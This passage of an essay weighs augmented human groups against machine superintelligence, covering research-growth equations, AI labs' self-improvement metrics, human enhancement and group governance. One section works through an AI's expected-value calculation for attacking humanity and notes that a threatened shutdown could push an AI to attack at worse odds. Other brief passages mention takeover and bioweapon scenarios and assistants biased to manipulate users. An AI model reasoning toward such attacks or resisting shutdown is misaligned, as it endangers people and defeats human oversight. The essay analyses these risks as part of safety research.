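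Others in the discussion questioned the argument itself. An ultraintelligent wasp might far surpass every other wasp and still be unable to build a simple computer, so being well ahead of one's peers doesn't guarantee being able to create something better. Good's definition also requires mastery of every field, which even a brilliant person wouldn't have time to achieve. A group has less trouble with this because its members can specialise, so the argument applies better to a team than to a person.

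Good's argument applies to people about as well as to machines, except on speed. If the machine is software, a finished design can run on existing computers immediately. It might take someone only an afternoon to think of a better way to educate children, but the children would still take years to grow up.

### The research equation

Economists often describe the speed of research with the equation

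dA/dt = θ × A^φ × S^λ.

Here A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. S is the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent φ shows how existing knowledge affects the search for more. It is positive if earlier discoveries help and negative if they have mostly used up the easy ones. The exponent λ shows how well researchers can work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is less than 1, there is a parallelisation penalty, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

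If λ is 0.5, going from 100 researchers to 150 makes progress about 1.22 (1.5^0.5) times as fast. If the same 100 people instead do everything 1.5 times as fast, progress is 1.5 times as fast, because they do 18 months of research in a year.

The case for enhancing researchers instead of hiring more of them is weaker than this suggests, because few enhancements speed up everything. If the researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments, and only their thinking and writing become 1.5 times as fast, then by Amdahl's law they work 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1.5), or 1.2, times as fast overall, which is slightly worse than hiring the extra 50.

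The equation also implies that enough researchers could make progress at any speed. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. Today, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements one after another. He argues that the available tools for dividing and coordinating research limit how many people can usefully work at once. An accurate simulator of the production line, for example, would let the engineers test many changes at the same time, and Engelbart's shared workspace had a similar purpose.

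The equation can also show when progress would speed up without any outside help. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this self-sustaining acceleration. With a fixed number of researchers, it requires φ to be greater than 1, so that a 1% rise in technology makes new progress more than 1% faster. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, φ is well below 1. But better technology can also make the researchers themselves more productive. If a 1% rise in A makes their research e% faster in this way, the condition becomes

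φ + e > 1.

For an augmented group, e tends to fall as the tools improve, because the work people still do at their old speed fills a growing share of the team's time. Suppose φ is 0.4, a tool takes over work that used to fill 70% of a team's time, and the tool's speed rises in step with A. At first, making the tool 1% faster makes the whole team 0.7% faster, so φ + e is 1.1 and progress accelerates. Once the tool is twice as fast, its work fills only 54% of the team's time, φ + e is 0.94, and the acceleration stops. At ten times the original speed, the tool's work fills 19% of the time and φ + e is 0.59. Cunningham and colleagues expect similar "growth spurts" in AI research if AI can improve only some parts of the process.

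The team could accelerate again by handing more of the human work to the tool, but each time it did, it would depend less on its human members.

### What more researchers have bought

Research has so far kept up its pace largely by employing more people. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of transistors on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Density had kept doubling about every two years, so the added researchers had maintained the pace without increasing it. Across the US economy, they found that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

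The chip figures fit the research equation with more than one value of λ. If λ is 1, the researchers do 18 times as much useful work, so each doubling must have become 18 times as hard. If λ is 0.5, they do only about 4.2 times as much, and the rest of the extra effort is lost to duplication and delay.

Commenters on *Superintelligence 5* disagreed about which of these causes matters more. One had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments, which won a Nobel Prize, were simple enough for many people to do. Within years, a publishable result required stacking large, flawless sheets of graphene and another material, with wires in exact positions. Each experiment after that was more complicated than the last.

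Another commenter blamed poor organisation and claimed that significant advances per scientist had fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. But this commenter counted advances using published lists. If a list includes only a limited number of discoveries per century, the number per scientist will fall as the number of scientists grows, even when science is thriving.

An augmented group could reduce duplication and delay, for example by sharing results more quickly, but the easy discoveries have already been made. *From Grind to Grasp* points out that progress can accelerate even as discoveries get harder, provided that researchers save enough work by sharing methods and results. Writing, printing and digital networks have all made this sharing easier. Trammell says researchers have barely studied how much parallel work can achieve. He suggests testing this by giving larger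 and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time.

### How long does one round take?

Even a strong feedback loop will be slow if each round takes decades. The times in this table are rough estimates:

| What improves | Time for one round | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' training | 5–10 years | Study and practice |
| Genes, through embryo selection | About 25 years | Children growing up |
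| Brain implants | Several years | Surgery, trials and approval |
| Software and working methods | Weeks to months | People learning to use them |
| AI models | Months | Training and testing |

Neuralink first implanted its device in a person in January 2024, and almost three years later it was only starting its first pivotal trial. AI companies move much faster. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

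Genetic selection is the slowest method in the table. A couple using in vitro fertilisation could test several embryos and choose the one with the highest predicted intelligence. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of two embryos would add an average of 4.2 IQ points, the best of ten 11.5, and the best of a hundred 18.8.

They assumed that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos had a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The highest of ten values from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 11.5 points (1.54 × 7.5). But a genetic test would have to explain about half of the variation in people's IQ to produce a spread that large. The studies that *SRG 4* lists from around that time explained only 1–2%. With a test that explains 2%, choosing the best of ten adds about 2.3 points.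 Later tests explain more, but still far less than half.

Shulman and Bostrom also considered repeating the selection in a laboratory, by growing new eggs and sperm from the chosen embryos' stem cells. They thought ten rounds of this might add as many as 130 IQ points. Nobody has done it with human embryos. All ten rounds could happen before any child was born, which would save centuries, but the children would still need about 25 years to grow up and train before they could work on the next improvement.

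Over 25 years, a company that releases four AI models a year would release 100 models. If each were only 5% better than the last, the total improvement would be about 130-fold.

A team can adopt a new model on the day of its release, without waiting for its members to change, so its tools can improve as fast as the machines do. Learning to use those tools well takes longer. People can learn one model's faults, as the chess amateurs of 2005 did with their programs, but that knowledge goes out of date whenever a new model has different faults.

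### What could a group borrow from machines?

Bostrom lists several advantages that a digital mind would have over a biological one. An augmented group could borrow part of each:

| Advantage | What a machine could do | What an augmented group could borrow |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Run on components about ten million times faster than neurons | Fast results on work it delegates |
| Copying | Make duplicates that have all its skills | Copies of assistants, documents and methods |
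| Editing | Change its own software cheaply and undo mistakes | Tools and rules that are easy to change |
| Shared memory | Give other copies what one copy has learned | A common record that members can search |
| Common goals | Make copies that want the same things | Agreements and incentives |

A machine may need many more steps for each thought, so components that are ten million times faster wouldn't necessarily make it think ten million times faster. Being easy to copy may be a more important advantage. The eleven researchers would need years to train a twelfth to their standard, whereas a company with a capable AI researcher can start another copy as soon as it has a spare computer.

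A shared record is easy to build, but reading it takes time. If each member of a team writes for one hour a day, then at the typing and reading speeds that Zheng and Meister list, each member needs over two hours a day to read what ten colleagues write, and 22 hours to read what a hundred write.

Trammell adds that AI systems presumably won't leave a company to start a competitor, as human researchers sometimes do. But today's copies share the same biases, which he considers a serious weakness. A hundred copies of Einstein might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. An augmented group therefore already has an advantage in variety, provided its assistants don't remove it. Trammell expects this advantage to disappear eventually, because developers can alter artificial networks much more freely than anyone can alter brains.

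One participant in *SRG 4* claimed that a team of people with better and better AI has no upper limit to its intelligence. Another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. Both could be right. A team could keep improving by delegating more, but the table suggests that nearly all the gains would be in its machines. The first participant accepted the point but answered that people would still have to supply the initiative and creativity. That is plausible for today's systems, but developers are working to give machines both.

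### How strong is the machine loop now?

The clearest existing example of a machine feedback loop comes from an augmented group. Researchers at AI companies use their best models to build the next ones, much as Engelbart's laboratory used the system it was developing for its own work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that recursive improvement can run through people, AI agents, automated tests and computers together, and doesn't require a single AI that rewrites itself.

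In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimated that the company's model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

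Anthropic based the estimate on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to do the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. The estimate also describes who did the work, so it doesn't show how much faster the research went.

OpenAI's figures come closer to measuring ability. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often its agents complete research tasks without help:

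| Kind of task | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

According to Infobae, the company warned that part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

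OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60 researchers with agents make the same progress as 100 without them, the agents make a team 1/0.6^λ times as fast. That is 1.67 times as fast if λ is 1, but only 1.29 times if λ is 0.5. The question was hypothetical, and the researchers may have meant the colleagues they would miss least. Even so, the calculation shows that agents can replace many people without speeding up research proportionally.

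Most of the important ideas still come from people. The researchers who did the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea they identified. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One researcher's idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Another had no confidence that people would stay ahead at generating ideas for much longer.

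An independent test found agents much weaker at original research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved only 15% of the improvement the human technique produced, although the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The experiment tested them against only one technique, so they might do better or worse on others.

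Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether the whole loop is strong enough to sustain itself. They measured AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and followed the loop through three steps:

1. One more point on the index raises a laboratory's research effort by some percentage.
2. Each 1% of extra research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient. They infer this from the fact that efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
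3. Each 1% of extra efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.

If one point raises research effort by 15%, it leads to about one further point, since 15 × 0.065 is about 1. If it raised effort by more than that, each point would lead to more than one further point, and progress would accelerate even without more staff or computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence on the first step, so they made a rough calculation. Engineers at Anthropic said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when its benefit to engineers may have been close to zero. A 9% rise in productivity for each point would produce that fourfold gain, because 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. At that rate, each point leads to only about 0.6 of another point, which leads to about 0.35 of another, and the gains shrink toward zero. To reach the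 threshold, the engineers would have needed to become more than nine times as productive.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. If the engineers' productivity doubled over the last four points, each of those points raised it by 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since told investors that AI may imminently speed up its research enough to cross a threshold in its safety policy.

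Other parts of the process could still slow the loop. The philosopher David Thorstad, in the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, names search, computation and storage as possible bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues write that progress might accelerate only in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics. In that case, an augmented group would quickly fall behind in those fields but have more time in others, such as hospital management.

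Today's AI laboratories are good evidence that an augmented group can improve its tools quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes one future that Anthropic considers possible, in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 while people still set the direction. If λ were 0.5, their research would be about 10 to 32 times as fast. But the researchers in such a company would stay much the same while their AI improved, and the company could use that AI without them.

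### Is the rival a single machine?

Good imagined one ultraintelligent machine, but in August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Many may run on the same model, but each has its own task and sees different information. They have to divide up work and combine results, as people in a large organisation do.

Some researchers expect the most capable AI to be a collective of this kind. Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that general intelligence might appear in a network of specialised agents that pass tasks to one another before any single agent has it. A publication by RAND, a US research organisation, goes further and claims that a distributed superintelligence already exists among the millions of AI models and agents now in use, and that together they can do things no single model can. They probably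 can, but a company can also do things that none of its employees could do alone, and this ability falls well short of Bostrom's definition of a collective superintelligence.

A collective of machines would face a parallelisation penalty too. If λ were 0.5 for AI agents, 30,000 of them would make progress only about 173 times as fast as one. Some experiments also have to run in sequence, and adding agents wouldn't shorten them. According to Trammell, once AI does all the research, an intelligence explosion could go ahead at full speed if the tools for coordinating agents improve as fast as the number of effective researchers grows. If the tools improve more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, the explosion would take longer. If they improve more slowly still, growth may become faster than today's without accelerating indefinitely.

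Both AI agents and an augmented group would therefore have coordination problems. But the agents can start with identical knowledge and exchange complete records of their experiments. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together when research shifts from humans to machines.

### Would one group of machines pull ahead?

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI project could overtake the rest of the world. Hanson thought growth would be widely shared. Farming and industry both made the world economy grow much faster, but no single village or company took over the world. Progress had come from many small improvements, which others could copy or buy. He expected AI to depend on the same kind of accumulated knowledge, which no small project could produce alone.

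Yudkowsky expected a single AI project to pull ahead of the others. Human brains are built much like those of chimpanzees, yet people have achieved far more, so he thought a few changes to how a mind works could make an enormous difference. A project that found such changes could use its AI to make further improvements, and would have little need to trade or share what it had learned.

AI's history since then partly supports both views. A single general-purpose model can now do many kinds of work, which suggests that general methods matter more than Hanson expected. But developers trained these models on text written by a large part of humanity and ran them on chips from a worldwide industry. Several companies have also built models of similar ability, as Hanson's view would predict.

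This could change if progress accelerates. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another. If AI capability doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 1.2 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every month, it is eight times as capable. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that small differences in technical skill could turn into large differences in power.

Augmented groups would do better in Hanson's world, because they could keep buying or copying other people's improvements. But people might share in the growth without contributing to it. Hanson expected that an economy run by machine minds might double within months or even weeks, and people who owned part of it could become extremely rich without doing any of its thinking.

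## Would an augmented group be safer than a single machine?

Augmented groups may improve more slowly than machines, but people might still prefer to rely on them if they are less likely to cause a disaster. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. If he is roughly right, a much slower route would be worth taking, provided it is safer.

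### Human values and human checks

The alignment problem is the task of making an AI system pursue what people want, and nobody has solved it for machines smarter than people. Enhanced people already share most human values. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, describes people as "pre-aligned". Modestly enhanced people would have the same kind of brain and the same emotions as everyone else, so they would be far easier for others to understand than an AI, even one trained to sound human.

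This argument weakens as the enhancement gets stronger, because a large change in how people think could also change what they care about. Vinge asked what fellow-feeling a mind that grows indefinitely could have with the person it used to be. We can therefore place the most trust in the values of people who are only slightly enhanced, but they are also the least able to match a superintelligence.

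People in a group can also check one another, but the benefit depends on who has to agree before the group acts. Suppose the eleven researchers are considering a dangerous plan, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The table shows the chance that the plan goes ahead.

| Who has to approve | Members judge independently | All follow the same assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Any one member | 69% | 10% |
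| A majority | 0.03% | 10% |
| All eleven | Practically zero | 10% |

If a majority has to approve, the group of eleven is over 300 times less likely than one person to go ahead with a disastrous plan. But if any member can act alone, a larger group makes disaster more likely. Requiring everyone's approval is safest, but it also blocks good plans. If each member has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good plan, all eleven will approve it only 31% of the time.

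A slower pace also gives people time to notice harm and correct it. Enhanced people would change over years, although their software could change in weeks. According to the Harvard Gazette, Glen Weyl argues that digital systems become dangerous when they are separated from people, because they lose the feedback that would keep them stable. But feedback from people isn't enough, since social media companies get it constantly from billions of users and Weyl himself blames their products for polarisation.

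### Buterin's case for merging

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in 2023 that people should gradually merge with AI. He reached this view by finding fault with the alternatives.

One alternative is for a single organisation to build superintelligence on everyone's behalf, but Buterin thought people wouldn't trust any particular organisation to do it. In each of nine small polls he ran on social media, most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting one group monopolise it, though his followers are not a representative sample.

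Another alternative is many AIs that keep each other in check. Buterin expected the strongest to pull ahead by improving itself. He had seen with Ethereum how hard it is to keep power spread out. One version of its software had a share of over 70%, which fell below 45% only because people deliberately worked to reduce it. Even if superintelligent AIs stayed in balance, he feared that people would live among them like pets.

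He therefore proposed starting with tools that people and AI use together, then moving to brain–computer interfaces, and perhaps eventually copying human minds onto computers. If people give feedback at every step of a decision, they have less reason to leave high-level planning to AI, so the AI is less likely to do something that conflicts with human values.

Having people approve an AI's steps would slow it down. If an AI takes one second for each of 100 steps, and a person takes ten seconds to approve each one, the work takes 1,100 seconds instead of 100. Buterin hoped that brain interfaces would shorten the exchange to milliseconds, but Zheng and Meister's estimate of how fast people think suggests that most of the ten seconds would remain. Buterin also argued that civilisations where people insist on staying in control would lose in competition with those where they don't. His own proposal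 has the same problem, at least until people can copy their minds onto computers, which nobody knows how to do.

### Can a group defend itself?

Buterin later argued that spreading capable AI widely would also help people defend themselves. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he criticised a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a superintelligence kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. He thought they had given the leading AI enormous new powers but assumed that everyone else's defences would barely improve.

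For example, Buterin estimated that better ventilation and air filters could cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, immediate detection of infections threefold, and stronger immune defences 1.5-fold. Together, these would cut it 18-fold, which would just about stop measles from spreading, since a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. A tenfold reduction, the low end of Buterin's range, would not be enough, and someone could design a weapon that spreads more easily than measles.

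Defences don't have to be perfect to deter an attack. Let W be the value to the AI of a successful attack, L the value of a failed one, N the value of leaving things as they are, and p the chance of success. The AI gains by attacking only if

p × W + (1 − p) × L > N.

If W is 100, L is 0 and N is 80, the AI needs a better than 80% chance of success for an attack to be worthwhile, so defences that reduce its chance to 70% would be enough to deter it. But this assumes the AI is already powerful and expects to remain so. If it thought people were about to shut it down, N would be much lower and it might attack at worse odds.

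Buterin also wants people to have AI that runs on their own devices and acts in their interest, so that it can warn them when a more powerful AI is manipulating them. He admits that all this is speculative. The protection also depends on the defenders' AI being nearly as capable as the attacker's, which becomes less likely if one company or country gets far ahead.

### Halting AI and enhancing researchers

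Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt the development of advanced AI and then consider enhancing human intelligence, among other options. They think enhanced researchers might be able to solve the alignment problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that researchers can't yet reliably tell a real solution from one that only looks convincing. They compare AI researchers to alchemists, who thought they were learning how to turn lead into gold. An alchemist could fail and try again, but humanity might not survive a failed attempt at superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people a step or two smarter than Einstein would notice when they were deceiving themselves and know when they didn't yet have an answer.

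If Anyone Builds It describes a "crack team" of genetically engineered geniuses, and elsewhere a large number of enhanced researchers with years or decades to work. Both versions rely on each researcher having better judgment, rather than on a collective intelligence that pools the judgment of many. Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt AI first because they don't think such researchers could win a race against AI companies. They accept that augmented groups would fail to keep up with machines, which is the last step of the claim about such groups.

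The plan depends on two things that may not happen. First, greater intelligence would have to bring better self-knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves note that scientists cling to mistaken theories, and some of those scientists were brilliant. Second, the halt would have to last for decades. CBS News reports that two members of the US Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, plan to introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. Even if it passed, other countries would need to pass similar bans.

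### Vinge's doubts

Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would prove clearly safer than AI, but he found some of his own proposals frightening. One reader of his draft pointed out that enhancing individuals would create a "rather sinister elite".

But machine superintelligence could create an even smaller elite. Kokotajlo warned in September 2026 that even if AI companies learn to control superintelligence, it will obey "a tiny handful of people". The risk that amplification will create an elite depends on how quickly it spreads. Most people could use a new AI assistant soon after its release, whereas surgery or genetic selection might remain expensive for decades.

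A delay in access also matters more if the enhancement is powerful, so unequal access is most dangerous if amplification works as well as its supporters hope. If early users become 5% more capable each year and everyone else follows the same path five years later, the early users stay about 1.3 times as capable as everyone else. At 50% a year, they stay about 7.6 times as capable.

Vinge also feared that evolution had made people treat competition as a deadly matter. A mind built from scratch might be kinder than one that inherited this tendency, or it might be much worse. People at least have thousands of years of experience in restraining one another. Today's AI isn't fully separate from human nature, because it learns from human writing, which contains plenty of rivalry.

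In a 2012 talk, Vinge added that technology empowers destructive people as well as constructive ones. He called them Breakers and Makers, and said that breaking things is always easier. A very small share of Breakers could be enough to cause a catastrophe. If one person in a million would use a tool this way, and a million people have it, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will. With ten million users, it is almost certain.

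Wikipedia made Vinge more hopeful, because its volunteers had protected it from vandals better than he would have predicted ten years earlier. He thought that a broad, good-natured network of people might pay enough attention to detail to give the Makers an advantage. But wide access is much safer for tools whose damage people can undo, such as by restoring a vandalised article, than for tools that could release a virus, which nobody can recall once it has spread.

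### Who supplies the assistants?

People in a group can lose their independence from one another if they all buy their assistants from the same few companies. In *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, Buterin (2026) warns of an AI monoculture. By his count there are at most about twenty major models, so similar that they "really are more like three". Openly available models don't solve this, because developers usually train them on the outputs of existing ones.

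Besides the danger that members will share a model's errors, its owner could influence them deliberately. Condorcet's theorem applies to a slight bias just as it does to a slight tendency to be right, so a small influence on each person can have a large effect on a big group's vote. If 10,001 people vote between two options, and their assistants raise each person's chance of choosing the owner's preferred option from 50% to 51%, that option wins about 98% of the time. Nobody would notice so small a change in their own thinking. Among the eleven researchers, the same change would raise the option's chance of winning only to about 53%.

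Using several suppliers would help if their models really differed. Buterin also suggests limiting what an assistant can do alone. It might pay for coffee, for example, but need confirmation from its user or an independent model before making a large payment. Such limits protect people from an assistant's actions but not from its advice, so Buterin wants people to have more control over the models.

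### When institutions no longer need people

Even if no company abuses its position, people could gradually lose influence to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people for two reasons. People can influence them directly, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Governments and companies also need people's work, and this may matter more than anyone realises, because no society has ever managed without it.

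Consumers in rich countries can easily buy coffee because they have money, which most of them earn by working. In the US, about 60% of national income goes to labour. If AI took over most of this work, much of that money would go elsewhere. A state that depended on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Those companies could also use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would make the change harder to resist.

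People might not notice their loss of influence at first, because they could be getting richer. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while labour's share falls from 60% to 12%. Workers' income doubles, but their share of the economy is a fifth of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a worse case, competition from AI for land and energy would make even basic goods unaffordable.

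Augmentation could delay this by keeping people useful. But companies that insist on close human oversight may lose to those that delegate more to AI. Through a series of decisions that each seemed sensible, the eleven researchers could go from using an assistant to only approving its work. People also have less reason to spend years learning a skill that AI will soon have, so fewer would be able to check the AI's work. A slow change gives people more time to correct mistakes, but that helps only if they keep the knowledge and power to do so.

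One objection is that governments already look after many people who don't work, such as children and pensioners, but they do so in societies where workers pay taxes and care about their families. Norway is a more encouraging example because it remained a democracy after it became rich from oil. However, it was a democracy before then, and it still needs its people's work.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions another assumption behind these scenarios, that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. Strikes or political unrest could slow progress, but only if people acted while governments and companies still depended on them.

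### Linked minds

Connecting people's brains might help them keep up with AI, but it could also weaken the checks that come from thinking separately. *Merging Minds* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, 2023) defines a collective mind as a network of two or more people who sense, think or make decisions together in real time. The paper classifies the technologies that connect them by how directly they act on the brain and how freely information flows between members. BrainNet, the Tetris experiment, acted directly on one player's brain but sent it very little information. A conversational swarm passes information in every direction, but only through ordinary text. Lyreskog and colleagues worry most about systems that would link brains directly and let information flow in every direction, which nobody has built.

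Such systems would make it hard to decide who is responsible for what the group does. According to the philosopher Michael Bratman, people act together if each intends that they do so, their plans fit together, and all of them know this. The eleven researchers meet these conditions when they agree to run an experiment. But if a brain link gave one of them a new desire, that person might not know whose it was, and nobody else may have intended to pass it on.

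The BrainNet experimenters had records of every message, so when a Receiver made a mistake because the software had falsified a message, they could tell that neither player was to blame. A network that transmitted desires would need similar records, and these would reveal some of its members' most private thoughts. Lyreskog and colleagues also note earlier concerns that outsiders could hack such a system and that users could lose control of their actions.

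Leaving could be difficult too. Someone might agree to join for one year and sign an instruction to be disconnected afterwards, but then want to stay. Doctors would have to decide whether to follow the earlier or the later wish. *When Two Become One* identifies this conflict between a patient's interests before and after merging, and warns that written instructions may not settle it. The other members may have come to depend on the person's memories or skills, which would give them a reason to stop that person from leaving. Lyreskog asks how many members a joint mind could lose, gain or replace and still be the same mind.

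Some people would welcome such a merger. The philosopher John Danaher defends a "hivemind society", and arguments for one include greater intimacy and success in achieving goals. But part of the safety case for groups is that members can disagree, refuse and leave. A group that merges more closely to compete with a machine has fewer independent people left to notice a mistake.

### Can well-meaning people form a badly behaved group?

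Even if all the members stay independent and mean well, the group may have no consistent goals of its own. Suppose three people rank three projects:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Chloe | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the group first votes between A and B, A wins that vote but then loses to C, so C is chosen. If it starts with B and C, A is chosen, and if it starts with C and A, B is chosen. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore decides the result. Vinge's warning about group software in politics applies here, because an assistant that organised the group's agenda would have this power even if everything it told the members was true.

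Groups also have incentive problems. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that members may pursue their own interests instead of the task, and that this would matter much more in a group building superintelligence. They think the problem is manageable if the members are visibly altruistic, become more intelligent slowly, and work in a well-designed institution. But they don't describe that institution, and they accept that people could reasonably fear a power grab.

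It would help to let a small minority block a plan. If any three of the eleven researchers could do so, almost no dangerous plan would go ahead, and the group would wrongly block about 9% of good ones, compared with 69% if a single objection were enough. Members would still need to judge independently, so they would have to form their opinions before consulting an assistant. They would also need to be able to leave without losing their livelihood or their records.

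Broad participation is harder when a decision depends on secret information, because a large group can't easily keep secrets. Buterin suggests giving each member an AI stand-in that can examine the information inside a protected system and reveal only its decision. But members couldn't see why their stand-ins had voted as they did, so a supplier could bias the stand-ins and control the outcome.

These safeguards take time, and rivals without them could move faster. Buterin therefore favours an international treaty on the most advanced computer hardware to slow risky AI development, while Yudkowsky and Soares want to shut down the leading AI companies. Without some limit on their rivals, augmented groups would be under pressure to drop their safeguards.
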